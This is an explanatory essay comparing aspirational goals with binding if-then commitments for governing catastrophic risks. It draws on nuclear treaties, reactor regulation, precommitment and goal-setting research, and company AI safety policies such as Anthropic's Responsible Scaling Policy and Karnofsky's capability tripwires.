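# Aspirational Goals and Binding Commitments in the Governance of Catastrophic Risk

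## What separates a goal from a binding commitment

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large, hard-to-reverse harm from events that happen too rarely for people to learn from repeated failures. A reactor meltdown is the standard example, and a pandemic from an engineered pathogen would be another. Some governments and companies now count advanced AI as another source. The people who govern these technologies have two main tools. They can announce a target and work towards it, or they can fix in advance what must happen when a given condition arises. Nuclear regulators, aviation authorities, drug agencies and AI companies have used both, and they disagree about how far to rely on each.

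Ordinary safety work relies on accident data. Road engineers, for example, have thousands of crashes a year to study and can tell fairly soon whether a new barrier works. Rare events don't provide enough data for this kind of check. Suppose an accident has probability p in each year that a reactor runs. The chance of seeing no accident in n reactor-years is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn), which falls to 5 percent when pn reaches about 3. An operator who wants 95 percent confidence, from the record alone, that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. A fleet of 400 reactors would take 75 years to reach that total, and engineers will have changed the design by then.

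Most of the harm also falls on people who had no say in the activity. A company can lose at most everything it owns, and a severe accident can cost far more than that, so even a firm that counts its own losses carefully will tend to spend too little on prevention. Firms also face pressure to carry on, because halting a plant or a product launch costs money that day and everyone can see it, while the benefit is avoiding an accident that probably would not have happened anyway.

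An aspirational goal is a publicly stated aim, vague or exact, with no fixed consequence for missing it. A binding commitment is an obligation whose breach has a consequence that the promiser cannot cancel alone. For example, a factory owner who breaks the terms of a permit cannot waive the fine. Self-imposed rules, such as a company handbook, are rules that an organisation writes for itself and can rewrite, whatever it calls them. A well-known example is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of the AI company Anthropic, which covers catastrophic risk from its own models. Anthropic first published it in September 2023, and by July 2026 the text in force was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance, counted eleven other companies with similar frameworks.

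An if-then rule names a trigger, which is a measurable condition, and the action that must follow when it is met. The Carnegie Endowment's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the pattern for AI, in which certain protections must be in place if a model has a certain capability, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. In a later Carnegie piece, Karnofsky (2024) included the more demanding commitment that developers will delay deployment if they need to. The if-then form does not determine whether a rule is binding, since a legislature can write the rule into law and a company can put the same words in a policy that it may later amend. Many rules of either kind also contain an escape clause, a written condition under which the promiser may stop complying.

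### Obligation, precision and delegation

A promise can be vague without being weak. The standard vocabulary for separating vagueness from weakness comes from international relations, where *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) measures how law-like an arrangement is on three scales. Obligation means that a rule legally binds actors, so legal procedures and remedies apply to their conduct. Precision means that the rule unambiguously defines what it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation means that third parties have authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it and sometimes make further rules.

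Bindingness, precision and the delegation of authority to outsiders are all matters of degree, and each can vary without the others. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to anyone outside the parties. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security in Europe, is moderately precise and explicitly non-binding. Governments began protecting the ozone layer in 1985 with a binding convention written in general, hortatory language. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, whose detailed rules made the duties more precise but no more legally binding.

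Abbott and colleagues deliberately excluded from their scales whether anyone complies with a rule and how much it requires. A conference declaration with no legal force can have the same substance as a treaty. A more precise rule is also not necessarily stricter. If motorists on a road normally drive at 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean ten less than usual, a sign reading "drive slowly" will slow them more than a limit of 55.

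Setting delegation aside for a moment, the other two scales give four combinations.

| | Vague | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament | A reactor operating limit: if a reading passes a set value, the operator must shut down |
| Non-binding | A company's pledge to develop a technology safely | An accident-rate target: cut fatal airline accidents by 80 percent in ten years |

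Article VI of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968; text from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs) obliges every party "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline or warhead limit and names no court to rule on compliance. Roscini, in *On Certain Legal Issues Arising from Article VI of the Treaty*, calls it "perhaps the most ambiguous provision" of the treaty. Yet in its advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (1996) held that Article VI obliges states to achieve "a precise result", nuclear disarmament in all its aspects. The judges agreed unanimously that states must conclude the negotiations as well as pursue them. On that reading, Article VI specifies the result states must achieve but not how or when they must achieve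 it.

No court has ruled on whether a particular state has breached that duty. The Marshall Islands sued the United Kingdom under Article VI, but in *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016) the judges split eight to eight on whether a legal dispute existed between the two countries, and the President's casting vote decided the question in Britain's favour. The prevailing judges reasoned that the Marshall Islands had criticised the nuclear powers only in general terms, so its statements did not establish that Britain knew, or must have known, that it was being accused of a breach. The case ended before the Court considered whether Britain had met its obligation.

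The treaty also provides for review conferences, normally every five years, but these depend on consensus. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the latest was the third in a row to close without an agreed text, and negotiators had already removed or weakened the draft's language on the urgency of disarmament. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, reminded reporters that the legal obligations remain. Under international law, a state that breaches a treaty incurs legal responsibility, which it cannot cancel by announcement. Article VI therefore meets the definition of a binding commitment, but only just, because without a ruling that responsibility has few consequences for a state.

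Vague wording does less damage where a strong third party can interpret it. The US Sherman Antitrust Act forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade", a phrase that could cover almost any contract, but American courts have made its meaning increasingly precise through precedent. Abbott and colleagues rank this combination of low precision and high delegation as nearly equal to fully developed law. They observe that where no such court or agency exists, the actors governed by a vague norm usually interpret it themselves.

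The scales are not fully independent. Abbott and colleagues concede that some treaty provisions are too general for anyone to assess compliance, which casts doubt on their legal force. They cite a US State Department manual under which very vague undertakings without criteria for performance often indicate that the parties did not intend a legal duty. Precision can also limit delegation. *The Concept of International Delegation* makes the general point that the more precisely drafters write a rule, the less they may leave for a court to decide. At the 1998 conference that founded the International Criminal Court, the United States pressed for precise definitions of every offence because it wanted to avoid giving the court broad authority. Over most of the range, though, drafters can choose how precise a rule is separately from whether it is legally binding, and governments regularly do.

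### The parts of a rule and the parts of a goal

A reactor safety limit is an unusually complete if-then rule. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* sets the requirement for every power reactor's licence. The rule applies when an important process variable, such as pressure or temperature, passes a limit set to protect the physical barriers against a release of radioactivity. For measurement, separate rules require the operator to test, calibrate and inspect the plant's systems. If the limit is passed, the operator must shut the reactor down, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, review the cause and record what it did to prevent a repeat. The federal rule sets no deadline in hours for the shutdown. Such deadlines are in each plant's own specifications, which form an appendix to its operating licence (Lochbaum, 2013, *Nuclear Energy Activist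 Toolkit #5*).

The Commission is the judge, since the operator may not restart the reactor without its authorisation. This requirement also creates much of the penalty. The section sets no fine, but the operator loses revenue from electricity sales until the Commission allows a restart. The paragraph on reactor safety limits has no exit of its own, but the matching paragraph on fuel reprocessing plants says the operator need not shut down if doing so would further reduce the margin of safety.

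Exit clauses need more scrutiny than the other parts of a commitment, because a badly drafted one can undo all of them. The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments restrict certain rights in a public emergency, but it defines the permitted grounds quite precisely, and a European court supervises their use. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is looser, allowing any state to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must send its reasons to the other parties and to the Security Council, but no one has the authority to reject them. Still, Abbott and colleagues note that drafters of arms control treaties originally included this clause as a restraint, since governments might otherwise have claimed an unconditional right to leave. A self-imposed rule is easier to escape than either treaty, because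 its author can change the text.

A goal has fewer parts than a binding commitment: an aim, a date, an owner, a progress report and a grader. One example is the goal for "moonshot" security research in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated, non-binding safety goals that the company has published since February 2026. Part of the aim was to build a prototype of the company's key workflows under extreme security practices. The target date for the first phase was 15 May 2026. The public page lists no owner more specific than the company itself.

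Anthropic reports its progress in dated entries in a public log. On 5 May it moved the deadline to 30 September, explaining that it had decided to put the resources into a broader security goal that it expected to benefit safety more. On 19 October it reported that, by its own assessment, it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the prototype goal, and acknowledged that it had not focused on corresponding physical security controls.

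No penalty followed the missed date, and none was due. Anthropic reserves the right to revise its goals, but promises to try not to weaken them simply because it cannot meet them. The log publicly records the old date, the new one and the stated reason, which gives employees, customers and critics something definite to complain about. People who study these tools disagree about whether such complaints change anything.

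### Where the positions part

Supporters of binding if-then rules think a promise protects the public only if the consequences of breaking it are set before anyone is tempted to break it. Supporters of aspirational goals doubt that anyone can write good triggers for a technology that is not yet well understood, and they expect an organisation to do more safety work if it publishes ambitious targets than if it promises only what it is sure it can do. Others would combine the two, with firm rules for the few dangers that people can already measure and goals for the rest. All three positions face the objection that only outside enforcement matters, which would make a company's choice between setting itself rules or goals much less important than it seems.

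Much of the disagreement over goals and binding commitments depends on evidence about how they work in practice. The value of a shutdown requirement depends on what regulators and operators do when a shutdown would be ruinous. Goals may not change behaviour at all, since an organisation can easily announce a target that it was going to hit anyway. Enforcement can also distort behaviour. Once money or a licence depends on a measure, people have reason to satisfy its letter and neglect its purpose, and to avoid making promises they might have to keep.

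The remaining two questions matter most for AI, where companies have written many of the rules for themselves. The first is whether one actor can bind itself while its rivals stay free to carry on and take its customers. The second is who checks whether a trigger or target has been reached, since the person best placed to do so usually works for the organisation that made the promise.

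## The case for binding if-then rules

Supporters of binding rules want to set the consequences of a breach before anyone actually has to stop. Philosophers and economists call this general technique precommitment, which means acting now so that one's later self or successor cannot easily give in.

### Precommitment

The usual illustration of self-binding comes from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and plug their own ears. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster used the story to explain self-binding as making one decision today to make another more likely later, by setting some cause to work in the outside world. A smoker can bind himself in this sense by throwing away his cigarettes and no longer buying them. Merely resolving to be strong doesn't count, and if his earlier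 resolutions failed, the next one probably will too. Binding also has to be easier at the start than self-control would be later. Ulysses meets this condition because he gives his orders while the island is still out of earshot.

The economist Thomas Schelling had come to the same idea through bargaining. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956), later the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), describes a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer says he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller doesn't believe him, because the buyer would still be better off paying $19,000 than losing the house. Suppose the buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so he would walk away, and a seller who sees the bet knows this. The buyer gains by giving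 up some of his freedom. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he kept seeing the idea at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

Safety commitments are promises, which Schelling also wrote about. He noted that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. This right lets a firm make credible promises, because nobody would lend money to a firm that no one could sue, or sign a contract with it.

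Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, argues that rational agents can resolve to stick to a plan and then do so, which would make burdensome precommitment needlessly roundabout. That may be right about one person resisting a temptation, but it helps less with a company, where the managers who made the resolution may have left by the time it matters, and where people living near its plant cannot observe how resolute anyone is.

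### Time inconsistency

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows that a government can fail to keep to its best plan even when it has sound judgement and good intentions. In one example, the best outcome is that nobody builds houses on a flood plain, but if houses do go up, the best response is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. The government can announce that it will never build the dams, but people can work out that it will want to protect the houses once they exist. They therefore build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams.

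The general argument needs only two periods. People act in each (x1 and x2), the government sets a policy in each (π1 and π2), and everyone agrees on a measure S of how well society does. People look ahead, so what they do in the first period depends on the policy they expect in the second. Write X1 and X2 for the functions that give their responses. By the second period x1 is history, and a government that simply does its best from there chooses π2 so that

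∂S/∂π2 + (∂S/∂x2)(∂X2/∂π2) = 0.

The plan that would have been best from the outset satisfies a condition with one more term on the left:

(∂X1/∂π2) × [∂S/∂x1 + (∂S/∂x2)(∂X2/∂x1)].

This term measures how the expected later policy affected what people did earlier. In the flood plain, it is the number of houses that people would not have built had they believed the announcement. It disappears only if expectations don't affect early behaviour, or if that behaviour makes no difference to society. Otherwise the government's plan is time-inconsistent, meaning that it is best when made but no longer best for the government when the time comes to act.

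Kydland and Prescott stressed that this can happen even when policymakers are neither stupid nor wicked. The government in their model cares about the same things as its citizens and considers the whole future each time it chooses. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, identified this as the surprising part, since the problem arises even when all households have identical tastes. The work helped Kydland and Prescott win the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics. They recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from one, and suggested that new monetary and fiscal rules take effect only after a two-year delay.

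A safety regulator can face the same problem. Suppose it threatens to close any plant whose owner skips an expensive upgrade. Once a city relies on the plant for electricity, closing it would hurt the city, so the regulator may reasonably grant more time. An owner who foresees this will skip the upgrade.

### An operator that breaks its promise

Private operators pose a further, simpler problem because they bear only part of the harm they risk. Suppose an operator has promised to stop work if a certain warning appears, and it does. Stopping would cost the operator 100. Continuing carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would cost society 50,000, of which the operator would bear 2,000, perhaps because that is all it owns.

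Society's expected loss from carrying on is 1 percent of 50,000, or 500, so the operator ought to stop. But the operator's own expected loss is only 1 percent of 2,000, or 20. Since stopping would cost it 100, it saves 80 by breaking its promise. It has this incentive even if it means no harm and judges the risk correctly.

If an enforcer imposes a penalty F on a broken promise with probability p, carrying on costs the operator an average of 20 + pF. Stopping still costs it 100, so the operator will keep its promise only if pF is greater than 80. F must therefore exceed 160 if the enforcer punishes half of all breaches, and 800 if it punishes one in ten. If the operator owns only 2,000, a larger fine adds nothing, so fines cannot hold it to its promise when the enforcer punishes fewer than about 4 percent of breaches. Schelling made the same point about a contractor who has no assets to pay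 damages and so may be unable to strike a bargain.

The operator itself may want this penalty. Suppose its neighbours will allow the plant only if they trust the promise, the permit is worth 200 to the operator, and the warning appears one time in ten. Keeping the promise costs 10 on average and leaves the operator with 190. If the neighbours work out that it would keep running the plant despite the warning, they refuse, and it gets nothing. With a large enough penalty, the operator gets the permit, and it never pays the penalty because it keeps the promise.

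The government in Kydland and Prescott's model goes wrong even though it shares its citizens' aims, whereas an operator's interests diverge from everyone else's from the start. Dangerous industries can have both problems, with an operator that wants to carry on and a regulator that finds it hard to insist that the operator stop. Supporters of binding rules therefore think that rules for operators are not enough and that the regulator's discretion needs limits too.

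### Other benefits that supporters claim

Writing a rule in advance also lets people settle the argument at a calmer time, before anyone knows whose project will suffer or has a finished product waiting to ship. When a warning appears, engineers who want to stop can point to the rule instead of having to win a debate against colleagues with revenue figures. This only works if the rule is binding, because if managers can reopen the question when the warning comes, the debate will happen then.

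Outsiders can also check compliance with if-then rules. For a reactor's pressure limit, an inspector needs a pressure reading and a record of what the operator did. This advantage comes from the rules' precision rather than their binding force.

If-then rules can attract people who disagree about how large a risk is. If safeguards against some danger cost 100 and testing for it costs 1, a sceptic who puts the chance of the danger appearing at 1 percent expects the rule to cost about 2. Someone who puts it at 60 percent expects the rule to cost 61 and to deliver the safeguards when people need them. Both can sign, even though they disagree about installing the safeguards today. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop such policies for AI, made this a main argument for them in *We're Not Ready*, an early post on the subject. He hoped that a broad consensus on conditions would make well-enforced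 regulation easier to get. The signatories still have to agree that the safeguards are worth having if the danger appears, and on whose test decides whether it has, or they will only have postponed their disagreement.

A binding rule may also make preparation start earlier. In the example above, an operator that intends to ignore the warning loses 2 on average from the chance that it appears (one in ten, times 20), so a modification that halved that chance would be worth 1 to it. An operator that knows it will have to stop loses 10 on average, so the same modification would be worth 5. A rule that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off is called a forcing function. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) listed this effect first among the original aims of the AI policies. By 2024, Anthropic had reported that its security and safety teams had "had to greatly ramp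 up hiring" to have the safeguards in its own policy ready in time. This is a company's account of itself, but it suggests that a self-imposed rule can have some effect on preparation while people inside expect the company to follow it.

### Karnofsky's proposal for AI

Karnofsky's September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment brought together most of these arguments for AI. In it, he disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published relatively detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had said they would write something similar. The idea has since become standard, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes if-then commitments as a key part of companies' safety frameworks.

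The primer's main example is Karnofsky's worry that a model could stand in for an expert adviser and so greatly increase the number of people able to make a chemical or biological weapon. His trigger, which he called a tripwire, is a model's ability to give a malicious person, through interactive guidance, a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He added in his notes that the person would probably have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and that a "substantial" chance might be anything above 10 percent.

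If a model has that ability, the developer may offer it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse such requests. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it. Karnofsky wrote that in practice this probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

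The three companies' texts matched this pattern to different degrees. OpenAI's framework allowed it to deploy only models that it rated "medium" risk or below with safeguards in place, and to develop further only those rated "high" or below. Google DeepMind's framework defined dangerous capability levels but let the company decide case by case which safeguards each one called for, so the "if" had no fixed "then".

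Karnofsky warned that voluntary commitments would not, in the long run, stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He said success would probably depend on qualified outside auditors and on regulation stricter than developers would choose for themselves. He sketched a timetable in which companies would experiment for a year or two, formal standards and audits would follow, and lawmakers could then turn the practices that worked into rules, perhaps after about two years. Because uneven enforcement could put careful developers at a disadvantage, he suggested an early escape clause that would let a company stop complying if a rival outside the system came close to building more capable models.

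Events did not follow the timetable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that political will for slowing AI where safety requires it had been well short of what he had hoped, and that he now favours aspirational goals over specific commitments. The 2024 argument treated company promises as prototypes for law, and his change of mind removes the step it most depended on without refuting it.

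### What the trigger measures and what a wrong threshold costs

A penalty's effectiveness depends on how clear its trigger is. Schelling warned that if the limits are not objectively defined, both sides will look for a way out when the time comes, because neither gains from carrying out the punishment. An operator and a regulator who both want to keep a plant open are in this position. Schelling's remedy was to attach penalties to things people can see, such as carrying a weapon rather than using one, even if the choice is somewhat arbitrary. A usable trigger is therefore often a stand-in for the danger, much as a sales commission is a stand-in for effort that employers cannot measure.

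With AI, there can be a wide gap between a dangerous ability and what a test measures. The ideal test of Karnofsky's tripwire would ask novices to make and release a real weapon with a model's help, and no one could run it. A laboratory version with a harmless substitute is possible but slow and expensive. Researchers could also have a human expert stand in for the model to find out which steps novices need help with. Karnofsky reported in 2024 that most tests instead asked the model simpler questions about tasks much easier than building a weapon. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the dangerous ability, but one that passes may or may not have it.

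METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template that the non-profit evaluator wrote for developers that trail the leading companies. Under it, a developer that cannot rule out a hazardous ability must put the safeguards in place or halt until it can. The template describes simple benchmarks as only approximate proxies for risky capabilities, and it leaves the threshold scores blank for each developer to fill in. Its reference figures suggest that these thresholds are hard to set. On one set of questions about laboratory protocols, human experts scored 79 percent, OpenAI's GPT-4o 57 percent and its o1-preview 73 percent. A trigger at 70 percent would have applied to o1-preview but not to GPT-4o, though OpenAI released the two models within months of each other.

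Developers can allow for such jumps by setting the trigger early. Anthropic's first policy called for new tests each time the effective computing power behind a model grew fourfold, and aimed for a sixfold safety margin, so that a model would reach the trigger before it became dangerous. Even so, Karnofsky thought it would probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous ability completely. People who regard the risk as huge and imminent are therefore unlikely to find any such framework cautious enough.

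In the operator's case, society gains from a stop whenever the chance of disaster is above 0.2 percent, because 0.2 percent of the 50,000 loss equals the 100 that stopping costs. Without a rule, the operator would stop only above 5 percent, so a rule can help when the risk is between those two levels. If the rule's trigger is 0.05 percent, some stops will cost 100 to avoid an expected loss of 25. If it is 2 percent, the operator may run at a risk of 1.9 percent, accepting an expected loss of 950 to avoid a cost of 100. Setting the trigger too high is much more expensive in this example than setting it too low, which is the usual argument for conservative triggers.

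A binding rule can be worth following even if most of its warnings are false alarms. Suppose that a stop costs 100, a disaster would cost 50,000, and a genuine warning means a 1 percent chance of disaster while a false one means no danger. Stopping at a genuine warning avoids an expected loss of 500, so obeying every warning is worthwhile as long as at least one in five is genuine. This depends on knowing roughly how bad and how likely the disaster would be, and for a new technology people may disagree about both by a factor of a hundred. If the disaster would cost 500 instead of 50,000, a stop at 1 percent risk costs 100 to avoid an expected loss of 5. People who doubt that anyone can write good triggers yet usually doubt these estimates rather than the arithmetic.

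Who sets the threshold matters as well. Elster (2000) came to doubt that people in politics often bind themselves. In *Ulysses Unbound*, he quoted a friend's remark that they try only to bind others, which he thought too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. Lawmakers have a good reason to bind operators, since outsiders bear most of the harm from a disaster. But lawmakers don't bear the losses from stopping, so they may set the threshold too low.

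When harm builds up in small steps, Schelling preferred a series of modest penalties to a single critical threshold. The enforcer could plausibly carry out each penalty, so everyone would learn from early cases what to expect later. A safety rule can follow this pattern by requiring more tests at one level, tighter security at the next and a halt only after that.

### A penalty the promiser cannot remove

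The operator had reason to obey the rule only because someone else controlled the penalty F. Suppose instead that the operator can cancel the penalty but loses c by doing so, through bad publicity, angry employees and lost trust. If c is below 80, the operator will cancel the penalty and carry on, however large F is. So a self-imposed rule holds only where rewriting it would hurt the company more than obeying it. Rewriting may well hurt, but how much is hard to tell in advance, and it is likely to hurt least when the company can give a respectable reason, such as a less careful rival.

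In a LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's 2026 post, a critic objected that a company has not committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Karnofsky replied that his case had always depended on government policy and had generally included escape clauses. The critic answered that Anthropic employees had described the company's policy to him as binding it to the mast. Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause, as GovAI reported.

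One way to make rules harder to rewrite is to delay when changes take effect. If a change takes two years to come into force, as Kydland and Prescott proposed, a company cannot use it to escape a warning that appears this month. METR's template requires a committee to approve changes two weeks before the company adopts them, but lets the company publish them on the day they take effect, so only insiders have time to object beforehand. Even a long delay works only if the company cannot shorten it, which again requires an outside body, such as a court or a licensing authority.

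Outside enforcers can also be persuaded to release a party from its commitment. In Schelling's example, the seller can go to the third party who holds the buyer's bet and offer a small sum to release the buyer, threatening to sell at $16,000 otherwise. The third party would collect nothing from that sale, so it has every reason to accept. Schelling suggested spreading the bet among many people, and imagined institutions that would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. A regulator that also answers for jobs or the electricity supply is a poor choice to enforce a commitment, and a court or an insurer with no stake in the operator's output would probably be better.

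A more drastic approach removes the forbidden option. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure rivals that it would not exploit a decisive lead in AI, distinguishes costly signals, which change what an actor wants to do, from "foreclosure guarantees", which make the act difficult or impossible. Under this distinction, a fine is a costly signal and being tied to the mast is a foreclosure guarantee. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes something close to a foreclosure guarantee for computing hardware. Owners could irrevocably lock their devices to a set of rules for a fixed period, and the devices could prove to others that the lock is on. Owners would renew the lock well before it expired, so that others would have warning if they did not. Such devices might enforce limits on the computing they carry out, but people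 would still have to test whether a finished model can help a novice build a weapon, and decide what test result would show that it can.

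## The case for aspirational goals

The operator in the earlier example kept its promise only because someone else could punish it. But people also work towards targets that carry no penalty, and psychologists have spent decades measuring how much difference these targets make.

### What the goal-setting experiments found

Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the psychologists who developed goal-setting theory, summarized 35 years of research on it in 2002. In the basic experiment, two groups do the same task, such as solving anagrams or selling a product. Researchers tell one group to do its best and give the other a specific, difficult target. People with the difficult target usually do better. In the meta-analyses that Locke and Latham cited, the gap ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person with a difficult target outperformed 66 to 79 percent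 of the do-your-best group.

Locke and Latham argue that "do your best" leaves each person to decide what counts as good enough, and most people settle for less than they could manage. With a specific target, people can see how far they have to go, so they try harder and keep at it longer.

The effect depends on people being able to reach the target, accepting it, and getting feedback on their progress. It is weaker on complex tasks, and a target can hurt performance while people are still learning the job, as happened in a simulation of air traffic control. For such work, Locke and Latham recommended learning goals, which ask people to find out how to do something rather than reach a score.

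This evidence favours exact safety goals over vague ones. A company's pledge to develop a technology safely amounts to a "do your best" goal, since the company decides what counts as safe enough. A target to cut fatal accidents by 80 percent in ten years leaves much less room for interpretation. But the experiments compare kinds of target, not targets with and without a penalty, so they don't show that a goal must be binding to work, or that a penalty would weaken it.

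The feedback condition is hard to meet for catastrophic risk, because accidents are too rare to show whether the danger is falling. A useful goal therefore has to track something people can observe, such as the number of emergency drills completed or the date a new security system starts operating. Like many triggers, such goals are only proxies for the danger, and an organisation might reach all of them without reducing it.

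### When goals go wrong

Even in ordinary business, an exact target can lead people away from what the person who set it wanted. In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) accepted that specific, hard goals raise performance but argued that managers set them far too freely, and they drew up a warning label for them. In one experiment they cite, students proofread a paragraph that contained both grammatical mistakes and blatant content errors. Students asked to fix either the grammar or the content were less likely to correct both than students told simply to do their best. In another, people with a specific, hard goal misreported their results more often, especially when they had fallen just short.

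The critics' business cases include the Ford Pinto. In the late 1960s Ford set a goal of selling a car by 1970 that weighed under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000. By the critics' account, managers met the deadline by signing off on safety checks that nobody had done, and the car could catch fire in a collision. In 2002 General Motors held 28.2 percent of the American market for cars and light trucks, and its executives wore pins with the number 29 to show their commitment to reaching 29 percent. The company offered interest-free loans to raise its share and lost money on the cars. No regulator would have punished General Motors for staying at 28 percent, so a goal can distort an organisation's judgement without any outside penalty.

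Locke and Latham replied that the critique rested largely on anecdotes, and that they had been among the first to warn of the dangers. They asked of the cheating experiment, "fair enough, but is this a typical finding?" Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) agreed in their rejoinder, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*, that the finding was not typical, and said that this was their point. They argued that most laboratory tasks leave people no room to cheat, take unhealthy risks or neglect anything unmeasured, so the experiments could hardly have found such effects. They also conceded that anecdotes don't prove causes, and that they could not yet say when managers should use or drop goals.

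So the original effect stands, but nobody knows how common the side effects are. The warning applies with some force to dangerous technologies, because Ordóñez and colleagues expected goals to do most harm where outcomes depend on one another, monitoring is difficult and people can cheat. A nuclear plant or an AI laboratory largely fits that description. But in their warning label, they advise managers to avoid harsh punishment for failure and to make the penalty for cheating far larger than the possible gain. An organisation can do both if it forgives missed goals that are reported honestly and punishes false reports.

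### Ambition and the price of missing

Harsh punishment also affects which goals people set. Suppose an operator can cut a risk by 30 or 60 percent, with equal odds, and cannot tell which until it tries. It values each percentage point at 1, pays a penalty K if it misses its target, and stops once it reaches the target. Ordóñez and colleagues describe New York taxi drivers who stopped this way, going home early on rainy days because they had already earned their usual amount.

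If the operator promises 30, it is sure to succeed and gets 30. If it promises 60, half the time it gets 60, and half the time it gets 30 and pays the penalty. Its average is

½ × 60 + ½ × (30 − K) = 45 − K/2.

The ambitious promise is worth more to the operator than a promise of 30 only if the penalty K is below 30. With a penalty of 40, the ambitious promise is worth 25, so the operator promises 30. The stricter rule therefore makes the public less safe, because risk falls by 30 percent instead of 45 percent on average.

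If the operator has a chance q of reaching 60, promising 60 is its better choice only if the penalty K is below 30q/(1 − q). An operator that puts its chances at 90 percent will promise 60 under any penalty up to 270, while one that puts them at 20 percent will promise less once the penalty passes 7.5. Heavy penalties therefore discourage ambitious promises most where the technology is new and engineers don't yet know what they can achieve.

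The argument holds only if targets drive effort. If an operator did all it could regardless of what it had promised, it would reach 45 on average even with a target of 30, and the penalty would lead it to promise less without making anyone less safe. The goal-setting experiments give some evidence that targets do drive effort, at least for individuals.

More seriously, the model gives the operator no reward for the announcement itself. Real companies win praise, customers and political goodwill on the day they publish a target. Suppose the operator earns 1 for every point it promises and another 1 for every point it achieves. With no penalty, promising 60 is now worth 60 + 45 = 105. But the operator could also promise 100, the complete removal of the risk, which it cannot achieve. If its staff treated that target as a slogan and cut the risk by only 30, the promise would still be worth 100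 + 30 = 130. The operator would therefore choose the empty target, and the public would be back to a risk reduction of 30.

In this version some penalty is necessary. The promise of 60 is worth more than the impossible promise if K is above 50, and more than the timid one if K is below 90. The penalty can also be a loss of credit rather than a fine. If the public takes back all its credit for any target the operator misses, the promise of 60 is worth 75 on average, the timid promise 60 and the impossible one 30. But people can only take back credit if they remember the promise and someone they trust checks the result.

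Ordóñez and colleagues describe how a chief executive who earns a bonus for hitting targets can get around such checks. The executive can mix easy goals with "what the hell" goals that nobody expects to meet. The average looks demanding enough, the easy goals earn the bonus, and neither kind leads to any extra work.

### Karnofsky's case against rules fixed too early

Holden Karnofsky made the case for if-then rules in 2024, but by February 2026 he was making a version of the argument from ambition. He had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so he was defending his own design and his employer's decision. He also described how the earlier rules had worked, which few people had seen from the inside.

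Karnofsky thought that a company that publicly links a safeguard with responsible development would hurry to put it in place, because lacking it would be embarrassing. He wrote that he had never expected the policies to work by being unbreakable. His best example is Anthropic's work against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The third safety level in Anthropic's policy called for strong resistance to jailbreaks that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons. Largely because of that requirement, Anthropic's researchers prioritized classifiers, which are filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers.

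Besides building the filters, Anthropic needed engineers to run them cheaply inside its products, other staff to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and the partners that host its models to run the same filters. These people had different managers, priorities and views about what was dangerous. Because of the policy, they all knew that the company's leaders wanted the same result. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without something like the policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

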